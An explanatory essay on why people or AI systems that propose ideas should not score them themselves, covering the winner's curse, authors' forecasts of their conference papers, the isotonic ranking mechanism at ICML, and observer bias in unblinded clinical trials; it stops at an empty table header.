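# Separating generation from evaluation in research: why proposers should not score their own ideas

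## What it means to separate proposing from scoring

Separating generation from evaluation means giving some or all of the scoring of ideas to a person or system that did not propose them. The two are combined when a researcher lists a hundred ideas for experiments, scores each one for how promising it looks, and tests the one with the highest score. A large language model can likewise list a hundred ideas, rate them and return the highest-rated one in a few minutes. Many practices in science, engineering and business exist to keep the two separate. Journals send manuscripts to outside reviewers, drug trials keep assessors from knowing which patients got the drug, programmers review each other's code before it ships, and companies hire auditors to check their accounts.

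The *proposer* is the person or AI system that produces an idea, paper, patch or proof. The *evaluator* scores it, and may be a person, a panel, a model, or a test program that runs the code and counts the failures.

### Four kinds of independence

The word "independent" covers at least four properties of an evaluator, though people often use it as if it meant only one. An evaluator can have any of these properties without the others.

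Independence of *identity* means only that the evaluator is someone else, as when a cook asks a guest to taste the soup. Independence of *information* means that the evaluator lacks knowledge that might sway the score. A teacher can arrange this by folding back the corner of an exam paper to hide the pupil's name. Hiding who made a thing, or which treatment it received, is called *blinding*. Independence of *incentives* means that the evaluator gains nothing from a high score or a low one. A surveyor who gets the same fee whether or not the buyer takes the house has this independence, but the seller's agent does not. Independence of *errors* means that the evaluator, if wrong, is wrong in a different way from the proposer. Two thermometers from one badly calibrated batch will both read two degrees high, so checking one against the other won't reveal the error.

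A husband who reads his wife's novel didn't write it, but he has much the same stake in liking it. A biologist who counts cells on her own slides after a colleague has shuffled the labels is still evaluating her own work, but she doesn't know which slide is which. Two referees from the same laboratory may have nothing to gain and not know who wrote the manuscript, yet both may miss a flaw that everyone in their laboratory misses.

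Software engineering has a similar scheme for "independent verification and validation", in which a team other than the developers checks the software. The engineering body IEEE divides the team's independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds, according to NASA's *IV&V Services Overview*. The managerial and financial kinds are mostly about incentives (who can pressure the team and who pays it), while the technical kind has more to do with information and errors. A National Academies chapter on the practice calls independence its most misunderstood feature.

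Errors are probably the hardest of the four to check, because shared mistakes look like agreement. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calculates how much evidence an approval carries when an evaluator approves nearly all good proposals but also 99% of bad ones (its *false-positive rate*). The answer is at most about 0.014 bits, where one full bit would double the odds that the proposal is good. If the same blind spot decides every answer, asking again does not help, because ten approvals are no more evidence than one, though they may feel like ten confirmations.

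### Separation in time and separation between people

One person can separate proposing from scoring by doing them at different times. For example, a writer can draft in the evening without stopping to criticise, then reread the draft in the morning. The main change overnight is in the information the writer has in mind, because the train of thought that made each sentence seem inevitable has faded. The writer is still the same person with the same incentives, and any error caused by a false belief rather than fatigue remains.

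A language model allows a cleaner version of this, because a user can delete its context, the text of the conversation so far. The preprint *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* counts two contexts as separate when the evaluating one has no access to the reasoning steps, instructions or hidden state that produced the proposal. It treats a fresh context as only a partial solution, because both conversations use the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and therefore share any mistakes learned there. The preprint reports that manuscripts judged ready in a long conversation drew new objections when pasted into a fresh one, and that this could repeat indefinitely. This is limited evidence, because the preprint stresses that the observations were informal, and after enough rounds the objections began to concern problems that were not there.

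Handing the score to another person can change all four respects at once, although it guarantees only the change of identity.

### Bias in the proposer's score

The familiar reason for separation is bias. Someone who has spent a year on an idea wants the year to have been worthwhile, both out of pride and because a grant or promotion may depend on it. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, collect examples from business and public works. Some of the optimism is deliberate, because promoters who understate the cost of their project gain an advantage over rivals. Overconfident chief executives are optimistic without intending to be, and overinvest in their own firms' projects even when this exposes them to personal risk. Fixing incentives would not correct the executives' bias, since their incentives already favour caution.

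The bias does more harm when it favors some ideas over others. A proposer who adds half a point to each of the hundred ideas inflates the scores but doesn't change the ranking, while one who adds it only to a favorite idea may cause the wrong idea to win.

### The selection effect

Suppose instead that the proposer has no vanity and scores the hundred ideas honestly, and that the scores are exactly right on average. The winning idea's score will still be much too high.

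To see why, write each score as the idea's true quality plus an error:

S = Q + E

Let Q and E be independent, each following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The largest of a hundred draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning idea's expected score is 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

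Quality and error have the same spread, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. Half of the winner's 3.55 is therefore expected to be luck, and the expected true quality of the chosen idea is about 1.77.

That is still a good idea, far better than a random pick, which would average 0, but its score overstates its merit. Picking the highest score means picking partly for error in the idea's favour, and the proposer then reports that error as merit. This overstatement is called the *selection effect*, or the winner's curse.

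If the proposer scores the winning idea again with the same misjudgement, the second score will also be 3.55, and the match will make the score look reliable. An evaluator whose error is independent of the proposer's will give the same idea 1.77 on average. Any one independent score may be off by a point or so in either direction, but it is not biased upwards, because it played no part in choosing the idea. An evaluator who shares part of the proposer's error will, on average, give a score between 1.77 and 3.55.

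The evaluator doesn't need to be wiser or more honest than the proposer for this to hold. In the example, the two are equally noisy, and the evaluator's only advantage is that it took no part in the choice. Removing the proposer's bias would therefore not solve the problem. A proposer who inflates every score by half a point reports an average of 4.05 for the winner, and without that inflation the average would still be 3.55.

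The name "optimizer's curse" comes from decision analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even when the estimates are unbiased. In a simulated choice among three equally good options, the expected disappointment was 0.85 of a standard deviation of the estimates. It shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because a clearly better option tends to have the highest estimate.

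Smith and Winkler's published figures for how fast the overestimate shrinks were wrong. With the options one unit apart, the paper gave 0.22, but the correct figure is 0.54, so it had understated the problem. A reader at a consulting firm pointed out an error in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. One case proves little, but it shows how an outside check can catch a mistake that the authors missed.

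The expected disappointment grows with the number of candidates. For options that are all equally good, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö put it at 0.56 standard deviations with two options and 1.74 with fifteen. Systematic bias adds the same amount however many options there are, so its share of the disappointment shrinks. When every estimate is half a point too high, bias accounts for all of the disappointment with one option and about a quarter of it with ten. So a proposer who can easily produce many candidates should worry less about overrating their own ideas and more about the error introduced by selection, at least on these assumptions.

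Vilkkumaa and Liesiö looked for this pattern in real decisions, using California road projects for which contractors submit sealed bids. A bid is in effect a contractor's score for its own proposal, where lower is better, and the lowest bidder won 86% of projects. Across 5,610 projects between 2000 and 2014, the winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final payments totaled $27.65 billion. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute about 24% of the $2.77 billion difference to systematic bias and about 67% to selection, and leave the rest unexplained. These shares are rough, because the estimate of bias relies on the 131 projects that attracted a single bid and assumes that contractors with rivals err in the same way as contractors without them. The 95% interval is 0 to 45% for bias and 49 to 82% for selection.

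A proposer can, in principle, correct for all this alone. The standard Bayesian remedy is to move each score towards the average of all ideas, and to move it further when the scores are noisier. In the worked example, the right correction is to halve every score, which turns 3.55 into 1.77. Unlike getting a fresh score, this correction requires the proposer to know how noisy the scores are, and a proposer who underestimates the noise will correct too little.

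The evaluator's score has to stay out of the choice, though. If the proposer and an equally noisy evaluator each score all hundred ideas and the idea with the highest average wins, the winner's expected true quality rises from 1.77 to about 2.05. But its average score is about 3.07, which is again too high because both scores were used in the selection. An unbiased estimate requires another score that wasn't used to choose the winner. This is the purpose of a *held-out test*, a set of data or tasks that the proposer never sees and that is used only for the final scoring.

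### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers have long distinguished having an idea from testing it. Bacon and Newton had looked for methods that would both produce knowledge and justify it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the view spread during the nineteenth century that a hypothesis should be judged by its consequences, not by how its author arrived at it. In 1840, William Whewell separated the "happy thought", for which he believed no rules could exist, from the work of developing and verifying it.

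The usual labels, *context of discovery* and *context of justification*, are newer. Reichenbach introduced them in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), where he contrasted the way a thinker finds a theorem with the way he presents it to a public. His distinction is between kinds of question, and most philosophers do not read it as a sequence in time. It also doesn't specify who should do the justifying. A mathematician who gets a theorem by a hunch and then writes out the proof has dealt with both contexts herself.

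The demand that other people do the checking came from sociology. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, listed "organized skepticism" among the norms of science and called it "both a methodological and an institutional mandate". He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are unusually honest. He believed fraud was nearly absent from science, and he credited this to "the exacting scrutiny of fellow experts". He gave no count of frauds, so his premise that fraud is rare is shaky. His argument about institutions can hold without it, because a field can arrange for work to be checked even if it cannot select for honest people.

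The psychologist Donald Campbell offered a third version in 1960, under the name *blind variation and selective retention*. A creative thinker produces many variations without knowing which will work, and keeps those that pass a test. Campbell thought all genuine increases in knowledge come about this way. A variation is "blind", roughly, if the thinker has no good grounds, before trying it, for expecting it to succeed. Simonton (2022) points out in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that this is not the same as being random.

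Gabora (2013) objects that creative work does not come in batches. When a painter makes a series of sketches, each sketch changes the standard by which she judges the next, so they are never rival candidates for one selection. This seems right as a description of work in progress, and it limits how far proposing and scoring can sensibly be separated. Nobody can generate ideas for long without judging them, but a proposer can let someone else assign the score that other people will rely on.

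### What separation can lose

The proposer often knows the idea best. She has tried the obvious variants, knows which instrument drifts, and remembers why the neat solution failed. A reviewer may have only an afternoon to read twelve pages. Lawyers face the same tension over the maxim that no one should be judge in their own case. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim a "misleading half-truth". Public law often lets officials rule on the extent of their own powers, and expertise is one of the considerations weighed against impartiality.

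Suppose that, in the worked example, the proposer's errors are half as large as before, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the outside evaluator's stay at 1. If the proposer chooses among the hundred ideas, the winner's expected true quality is about 2.24. If the evaluator chooses, it is 1.77, about a fifth lower. But the proposer will still overrate the winner, scoring it at about 2.80 on average, so there is a case for letting the proposer pick the idea and having someone else score it. This relies on the strong assumption that the proposer has no pet ideas.

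How much a proposer's inside knowledge helps also depends on the idea. Simonton defines an idea's creativity as the product of its originality, usefulness and surprise, where surprise means how little the creator knew beforehand about whether the idea would be useful. By this definition, proposers know least in advance about the usefulness of their most creative ideas. For a routine extension of last year's experiment, the proposer's judgement may well be the best available.

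The proposer could brief the evaluator, but this would pass on the proposer's advocacy along with their knowledge. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* mentions that model critics often changed a harsh verdict to a favourable one after hearing an author's defence. Without a control, it is unclear whether the defence misled those critics or corrected them.

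## How authors rate their own papers and arguments

Large machine learning conferences are a good place to compare proposers' scores with evaluators' scores, because thousands of authors submit papers on the same day and learn the outcome a few months later. These conferences review full papers, and acceptance usually counts as final publication. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors who submitted to NeurIPS 2021, one of the most prestigious of these conferences, which received 9,034 papers from 23,882 people.

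Four days after the deadline, they asked every author to estimate the percentage chance that the conference would accept each of their papers. They told authors, as a guide, that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. They also asked authors with more than one submission to rank them by scientific contribution. In August, once the first reviews were out, they asked whether reading the reviews had changed the authors' opinion of their own papers. Authors knew that their answers could not affect the decisions and that no reviewer or co-author would see them.

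The acceptance question drew 9,907 forecasts, about 27% of the possible number, covering roughly 70% of the papers. The response rate was 35.5% for the ranking and 12.3% for the question about changed opinions.

Authors' median forecast of their papers' chance of acceptance was 70% and the mean was 67.7%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of papers. The respondents' papers did about as well as submissions overall, with 27% of the forecasts made for papers that were accepted. Forecasts of up to about 35% were close to the actual acceptance rate. Above that level, papers with higher forecasts were not more likely to be accepted. More than 5% of all forecasts were 100%.

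Experience helped only a little. The mean squared error of the forecasts was 0.33 among senior authors whom the conference had invited to oversee reviewing, and 0.36 among those invited to review. Answering 25% every time would have given a lower error, about 0.19. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the excess error may be tactical, since an author who feared a leak had a reason to exaggerate.

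### How much of the gap is noise

When an author ranked one of their papers above another and the conference accepted only one of the two, it accepted the lower-ranked paper 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two joint papers disagreed with each other almost as often, 32% of the time, although they know the work about equally well and both want it to succeed. The 34% figure therefore adds little evidence that authors judge their own work poorly.

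These two figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate authors and reviewers are. Suppose that every pair of papers has a true order, that each author gets it right with probability *p*, and that authors' errors are independent. Two co-authors disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.32 gives *p* = 0.8. For such an author to disagree with the conference 34% of the time, the conference's decisions must be right about 77% of the time. On these assumptions, authors and reviewers are about equally good at telling which of two papers is better. But co-authors talk to each other and probably share some mistakes, in which case *p* is below 0.8 and reviewers are more accurate than authors.

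So a rejection is weak evidence that the author misjudged the paper. An author who gave a good paper a 90% chance may have judged its quality correctly but overestimated how reliably reviewers would recognise it. Authors do seem to make this mistake. In 93% of pairs, they expected the conference to prefer the same paper they did, but when it accepted only one of the two, it chose the one they preferred 66% of the time.

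Noise in the committee's decisions can explain many of the individual disappointments, but it doesn't change how many papers are accepted, so the average forecast should still have been about a quarter. The average excess of some 40 points has to come from optimism or exaggeration.

Rastogi and colleagues suggest that papers may have no objective order of merit. In about half of the responses to the August question, authors reported that their opinion of their paper had changed. Even for rejected papers, authors reported in more than 30% of responses that the reviews had made them think better of the paper.

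### One's own argument in a stranger's name

Authors and reviewers differ in what they know as well as in who wrote the paper, and a survey cannot separate the effects of the two. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) came closer by showing people their own arguments as if someone else had written them.

The researchers gave 237 people, recruited online, five short logic problems. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and explained their choice. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers falsely reminded participants that they had chosen a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as another participant's.

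Afterwards 53% of participants said they had noticed the swap, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They were fairly good at choosing which arguments to reject, turning down 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. A second experiment with 174 people gave nearly the same figures: 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

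The second experiment also tested how critical people are of an argument while they are writing it. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could revise it as they did so. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference well within chance, so writing out their reasons did almost nothing to filter out wrong answers.

There are two reasons for caution. First, people who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the swap, so the analysis left out many of the better reasoners. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine report on the study, points out that some of those who remained may not have been paying attention. Second, besides changing the author's name, the swap included a false reminder that led participants to believe they held the opposite view. Trouche and colleagues think that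 people examine any argument more closely when they disagree with its conclusion. If so, a colleague who already agrees with the author may be nearly as lenient as the author. Under the extra scrutiny, participants also rejected more than 40% of their own sound arguments.

### Creators and managers in the circus

Nobody can look up whether a new idea will succeed, as they could the answer to a logic problem. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, studied forecasts of success in the circus, where performers create the acts and managers decide which ones go into a show. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* reports that the forecasters included 177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs. Another 150 came from outside the circus. Each forecaster watched ten videos of acts and predicted how the public would respond.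 Berg then showed the videos to 13,248 members of the public, who rated an act, could share it, and could give the performers part of a small cash bonus.

Creators forecast the success of other people's new acts better than managers did, but lost this advantage with their own, which they overrated. Managers did no better than outsiders, and people with both jobs fell between creators and managers.

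Most of the managers had once been creators (Lee, 2016), so unfamiliarity with the craft does not explain why they judged acts poorly. Berg argues that people who only evaluate come to rely on what has worked before and therefore undervalue novel acts. But people who become managers may differ from those who keep performing, so he also ran a laboratory experiment in which he assigned the roles at random. Some participants thought up new products while others wrote down criteria for judging them, and then everyone ranked the same four product ideas. Those who had thought up products were more likely to rank the best idea first. However, that idea was also highly novel, so participants who preferred novel ideas regardless of quality would have ranked it first too.

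If Berg is right, the best evaluator of an idea is someone else who does the same kind of work as the proposer. Such a person has most of the proposer's skill and no stake in the idea.

### The isotonic mechanism

Conferences still have strong reasons to ask authors to rate their own papers. Authors usually know their work best and can give an opinion in minutes, while reviewers are scarce and their scores are noisy. Conferences need a way to collect what authors know without inflating the ratings.

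In 2021 Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed to ask authors only for a ranking of their own submissions. His *isotonic mechanism* (the word means "order-preserving") then changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to make them fit that ranking. If the reviewers' average scores are *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the adjusted scores *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the ones that minimise

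(*y*₁ − *r*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *r*₂)² + …

while never placing a paper above one that the author ranked higher.

Suppose an author ranks three papers A, B, C from best to worst, and the reviewers give them 5, 7 and 3. The reviewers' scores put A and B in the opposite order. The smallest change that makes the scores consistent with the author's ranking is to give A and B their average, 6, and leave C at 3. (If that average had been below C's score, the adjustment would have averaged all three.) If the true qualities are 6.5, 5.5 and 3, the total squared error falls from 4.5 to 0.5. If the reviewers had been exactly right and the author wrong, the adjustment would have raised the total squared error from 0 to 2.

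The three scores add up to 15 before and after, whatever the ranking, so an author cannot use the ranking to raise all her papers' scores at once. She might still gain by ranking them falsely, depending on what she wants.

Suppose A is better than B, and reviewers give A 7 and B 5 in 70% of cases and the reverse in the other 30%. If the author ranks them honestly, the scores stay at 7 and 5 in 70% of cases and become two 6s in the rest. If she reverses the ranking, she gets two 6s in 70% of cases. She therefore does better by being honest if she prefers a 7 and a 5 to two 6s, perhaps because one outstanding paper helps her career more than two decent ones. The same reasoning holds for longer lists, provided the author knows the true order, reviewers err in the same way on every paper, and each extra point is worth more to her than the last.

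A fixed cut-off breaks the last condition. If the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, she gets an average of 1.3 of papers A and B accepted by ranking them honestly, and 1.7 by ranking them falsely. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to commentators on their work, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a strong paper could help a weak one get accepted in this way, although conferences seldom apply a pure cut-off. They also acknowledge that authors may favour papers on which they are first author, and that a professor may favour the paper of a student who is about to look for a job.

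### What happened at ICML

*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the mechanism's first large trial, at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The researchers told authors that their rankings would not affect decisions, and received rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions. The papers that authors ranked highest went on to average 4.80 from reviewers on a ten-point scale, against 4.50 for those they ranked lowest. The conference accepted about 38% of the top-ranked papers and 26% of the bottom-ranked ones.

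Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so the researchers used other reviews as a stand-in. They picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted these single scores to fit the authors' rankings, and measured how well the results predicted the average of the paper's remaining reviews. The mean squared error fell from 2.57 to around 2, a reduction of 19 to 23% depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

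This result is real but easy to overrate. It shows that authors can help predict what other reviewers will think, which is not the same as merit. A conference also averages three or four reviews, so its scores are already less noisy than a single review. Some of the gain would probably appear even if the authors' rankings were worthless, because averaging two noisy scores removes noise whichever paper is better.

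One of their checks bears on that last doubt. The 81 papers with the highest adjusted scores included 32 of the 81 that ICML had selected for talks. When Su and colleagues reversed the rankings of a random fifth of authors, the number fell to 26, so the rankings did carry information. But the 81 papers with the highest unadjusted scores included 31, only one fewer than with the adjustment. The comparison slightly favors the unadjusted scores, because the conference saw them when it chose the talks.

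Citations are better evidence of authors' judgement, since they do not come from the reviewers. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) followed the ICML 2023 submissions after the conference. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, report that over 16 months the papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations on average as those they ranked lowest, and that the rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did. The pattern also held among rejected papers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' top choice. For authors with two papers, chance would have put about 11 of the 22 on top, so this is strong but not overwhelming evidence. Authors may also promote their favourites harder, which would raise the citations without showing better judgement.

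ICML collected rankings again in 2024 and 2025, and began to use them in 2026. Authors with several submissions can choose to rank them, and the organisers compute the difference between each paper's adjusted and original scores. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, see only whether the difference is large or small, not whether the author rates the paper higher or lower than the reviewers do. They can then bring in another reviewer or reread the existing reviews. Su and colleagues planned to report the results later in 2026.

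In the 2026 design, when co-authors submit different rankings, ICML runs the mechanism once for each author and averages the results. This method reduced error the most in 2023, but Su's team had noted that, unlike two slightly less accurate alternatives, it does not in general guarantee that authors do best by ranking honestly. The lower stakes probably matter more than the missing guarantee, since a ranking can only prompt a second look. In the 2023 survey, 59.4% of authors said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it counted.

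Most of the evidence for the mechanism comes from the people who proposed it. Weijie Su devised it, co-wrote the analysis of the 2023 trial, and was Integrity Chair of the conference that adopted it. The main independent evidence is less favorable. Rastogi and colleagues objected that the method treats the author's ranking as a gold standard, although co-authors contradict each other about a third of the time. The rate of disagreement in the ICML data is similar, between 26 and 31%. This weakens the claim that an author knows the true order, but a ranking with some errors can still make review scores more accurate.

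The benefit also goes mostly to prolific authors, because a longer ranking contains more information. The error fell by more than half for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each, and by about 15% for authors with two papers. An author with one paper has nothing to rank, but 77% of the 2023 submissions had at least one author with several papers.

### What a ranking keeps and a score loses

An author's absolute score for her paper reflects both its quality and her general optimism, and a reader who sees "70%" cannot tell how much comes from each. Optimism that she applies equally to all her papers doesn't affect how she ranks them. In 2023, the ICML authors estimated on average a 36.6% chance that reviewers would score their lowest-ranked paper at least as high as their highest-ranked one, and this happened to 42.2% of them. They were slightly overconfident, but by less than 6 percentage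 points, compared with about 40 for the NeurIPS authors when they forecast acceptance.

Having an author rank their own papers removes the author's optimism, but the ranking does not show how good the papers are. The best of five weak papers and the best of five strong ones both come first. It is therefore sensible for the author to rank the papers and for reviewers to judge how good they are. This arrangement does not protect against favouritism towards one paper.

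Authors may also be worse at ranking ideas they have not yet developed. In five experiments, Berg (2019) asked people to rank their own rough ideas by creative potential before developing them, and they tended to rank the idea with the most potential too low. The ICML authors ranked finished papers, whose results they already knew.

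## Clinical trials in which the same outcomes were scored blinded and unblinded

A few clinical trials come much closer than surveys of authors to isolating the effect of what an evaluator knows. In these trials, two assessors score the same patients on the same outcome, but only one knows which treatment each patient received. Because the patients are the same, a consistent gap between the two sets of scores must come from the assessors or from how they examined the patients.

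A well-known example is a trial of plasma exchange, a procedure that replaces the liquid part of the blood, for multiple sclerosis. Neurologists who knew which patients had received the treatment found a statistically significant benefit, but those who didn't know found none. This discrepancy appeared only at some time points and for only one of the two treatments tested, so the example is weaker than its fame suggests.

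### Results by type of outcome

For *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues searched for every trial of this kind with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. They got usable data from 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required a good deal of judgement to score.

They compared the assessors using odds ratios. The odds of failure in a group are the number of patients who fail divided by the number who don't. The odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. Dividing the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' gives a *ratio of odds ratios*, which is below 1 when the unblinded assessors rated the treatment more favourably. The average ratio was 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Ratios for individual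 trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and 15 of the 21 were below 1.

Suppose that blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.80. With the average bias of 0.64, assessors who knew the treatment would find 0.80 × 0.64, or about 0.51. If half of the control patients fail, 44% of treated patients fail at an odds ratio of 0.80 and 34% at 0.51, so the apparent benefit grows from about 6 percentage points to 16. At the ends of the 95% interval for the average bias, the unblinded odds ratio would be 0.34 or 0.77, so the average bias could be very large or barely noticeable.

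The same team reviewed two other types of outcome. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, that used measurement scales such as a symptom severity score. Unblinded assessors found effects that favoured the treatment by 0.23 standard deviations more than blinded assessors did (interval 0.06 to 0.40). This made the average effect look 68% bigger, which implies that blinded assessors found an effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

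*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) covers trials that measure the time until an event, such as a disease getting worse. These trials report a hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two groups. In ordinary trials, the unblinded assessors' hazard ratio was on average 0.73 times the blinded assessors' (interval 0.57 to 0.93). The three reviews together drew on 51 trials.

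### A handful of patients

In the trials with yes-or-no outcomes, blinded and unblinded assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients. In the median trial, changing the verdict on only 3% of patients would have removed the bias, so most of the disagreements must have cancelled out.

Such a small number of patients can matter because an odds ratio depends on the difference between two small counts. Suppose a hypothetical trial has 172 patients, the median size in the 2012 review, with 86 in each group. Blinded assessors count 20 failures among the treated patients and 24 among the controls, for an odds ratio of 0.78. An assessor who knows the treatment gives the same scores except for five treated patients, whom she considers borderline and counts as successes. The odds ratio falls to 0.55, although the two sets of scores agree for 97% of patients. High agreement is therefore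 weak evidence that an assessor is unbiased.

### Knowledge and hope

The unblinded assessors in the 2012 review were more lenient than the blinded assessors towards both control and treated patients, and the bias came from their extra leniency towards the treated patients. They counted 18% fewer failures in the control groups (563 against 686) and 35% fewer in the treated groups (421 against 649).

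This pattern doesn't look much like cheating, because someone rigging a trial could mark down the control patients, and on average these assessors marked them up. Hróbjartsson and colleagues trace the bias to the assessors' predispositions, such as hope or expectation, and an assessor can hope a treatment works without having invented it. They also rated how involved the unblinded assessors were in each trial, as a rough sign of how much those assessors wanted the treatment to succeed, and found no significant link with the size of the bias. With only 21 trials they could easily have missed one, so this is weak evidence that involvement doesn't matter.

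Better evidence comes from a few trials in which the bias ran the other way. They compared an oral drug for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection, with the established intravenous drug. The unblinded assessors favoured the intravenous drug (ratio of hazard ratios 1.33, interval 0.98 to 1.82). They may have doubted that a pill could match an infusion. If so, their scores reflected their expectations about the two drugs rather than a general preference for new treatments.

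The averages also mix trials whose assessors had strong hopes with trials whose assessors were close to neutral. The 0.64 figure therefore probably understates the bias among hopeful assessors and overstates it among neutral ones. For this reason, Hróbjartsson's team advise against using the average to correct any particular trial's result.

### Comparisons between trials

Few trials score the same outcomes both blinded and unblinded. Most research on blinding instead compares different trials of the same treatment, some with blinded assessors and some without. In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016), Page, Higgins and colleagues combined four such studies and found a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (interval 0.90 to 1.13), which is practically no difference. But those studies pooled objective and subjective outcomes, which could have diluted a bias that affects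 only the subjective ones.

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), a study known as MetaBLIND, examined assessor blinding for subjective outcomes only. It used 46 meta-analyses, each of which combines trials on the same medical question, covering 397 trials in total. About half of the trials had blinded assessors. The ratio was again 1.01, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.18. Dilution can't explain this result, because all the outcomes were subjective.

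Hróbjartsson, who led the three reviews that had found a large bias, conceived MetaBLIND with Moustgaard. The team wrote that the result surprised them and offered three possible explanations without choosing between them: blinding matters less than people think, comparisons between trials are unreliable, or the estimate is too imprecise. The last explanation deserves some weight, because the intervals from the 2012 review and from MetaBLIND overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, and a bias that lowers the odds ratio by about a tenth would fit both.

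*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials that recorded the side effects of medicines and also found no difference linked to assessor blinding (ratio 1.00, interval 0.94 to 1.07).

### What each design can miss

Trials with blinded assessors differ from other trials in many ways. In MetaBLIND, they more often hid upcoming treatment assignments from the staff who enrolled patients, and they lost fewer patients during the study. These differences should make unblinded trials look more biased than unblinded assessment alone would, so a null result is harder to dismiss.

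Other differences between trials could hide a real bias, however. Some trials test a treatment under everyday conditions, with a broad mix of patients who don't always take it as prescribed. These trials tend to find smaller effects and may be less likely to use blinding. Suppose unblinded assessment multiplies the odds ratio by 0.80, but the treatment works less well in the unblinded trials, so their true odds ratio is 1.25 times as high. The two effects cancel exactly (0.80 × 1.25 = 1), so comparing blinded with unblinded trials would show no difference even though every unblinded trial is biased.

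Mislabelling trials as blinded or unblinded would also push the result towards 1. Many published reports don't state who was blinded, so Moustgaard and colleagues often had to infer it, for example by assuming that a placebo trial described as "double blind" had blinded assessors. Excluding the trials whose status was unclear changed the result little, but too few trials stated their status explicitly to analyse those alone. The design also can't cover questions on which every trial uses blinding, and researchers may have the most reason to fear bias on those questions.

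Trials that score the same patients twice avoid most of these problems, but they are rare and atypical. Of the 21 in the 2012 review, 15 tested surgery or another procedure. The blinded and unblinded assessments also often differed in more than blinding. In some trials nurses did one and physicians the other, or one assessor saw the wound while the other saw a photograph, and none of the 21 was free of every such complication. These differences did not clearly affect the results. Applying the results to ordinary trials also assumes that assessors behave the same way when nobody else is scoring their patients. An assessor who knows that a blinded colleague will score the same patients may take more care, in which case the bias in ordinary trials would be larger.

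Within-trial comparisons seem better for testing whether knowing the treatment can change an assessor's scores, because the blinded and unblinded scores are for the same patients. They are less useful for estimating how much bias there is in medicine as a whole.

### How much room the measure leaves for judgement

Knowing which treatment a patient received can easily affect an assessor's judgement of whether a wound has healed, but not of whether the patient has died. Bias from unblinded scoring should therefore grow with the amount of judgement a measure requires, but the evidence for this is mixed.

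For the 2012 review, researchers rated each outcome's subjectivity from 1 to 5, using copies of the trial reports with the relevant results blanked out. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.55 (interval 0.32 to 0.95) for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 (0.56 to 1.54) for moderately subjective ones. The trend is in the expected direction but could easily be chance (P = 0.27). The review included no clearly objective outcomes, such as death, so it could not test the bottom of the scale.

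MetaBLIND found no such trend. Its ratios for outcomes of low, moderate and high subjectivity were 0.94, 1.05 and 1.10, which if anything run in the opposite direction, although the intervals are wide and overlap. The clearest support for the trend comes from one of the studies that Page and colleagues reviewed, which compared trials with and without "double blinding". The ratio was 0.77 (0.61 to 0.93) for subjective outcomes and 1.07 (0.78 to 1.48) for deaths. But double blinding also keeps patients or their doctors from knowing the treatment, so the difference may not be due to the assessors.

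### The later review and its certainty ratings

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) gathered 47 studies of blinding and rated how trustworthy each pooled result was. Its results on assessor blinding for yes-or-no outcomes were as follows.

| Evidence | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
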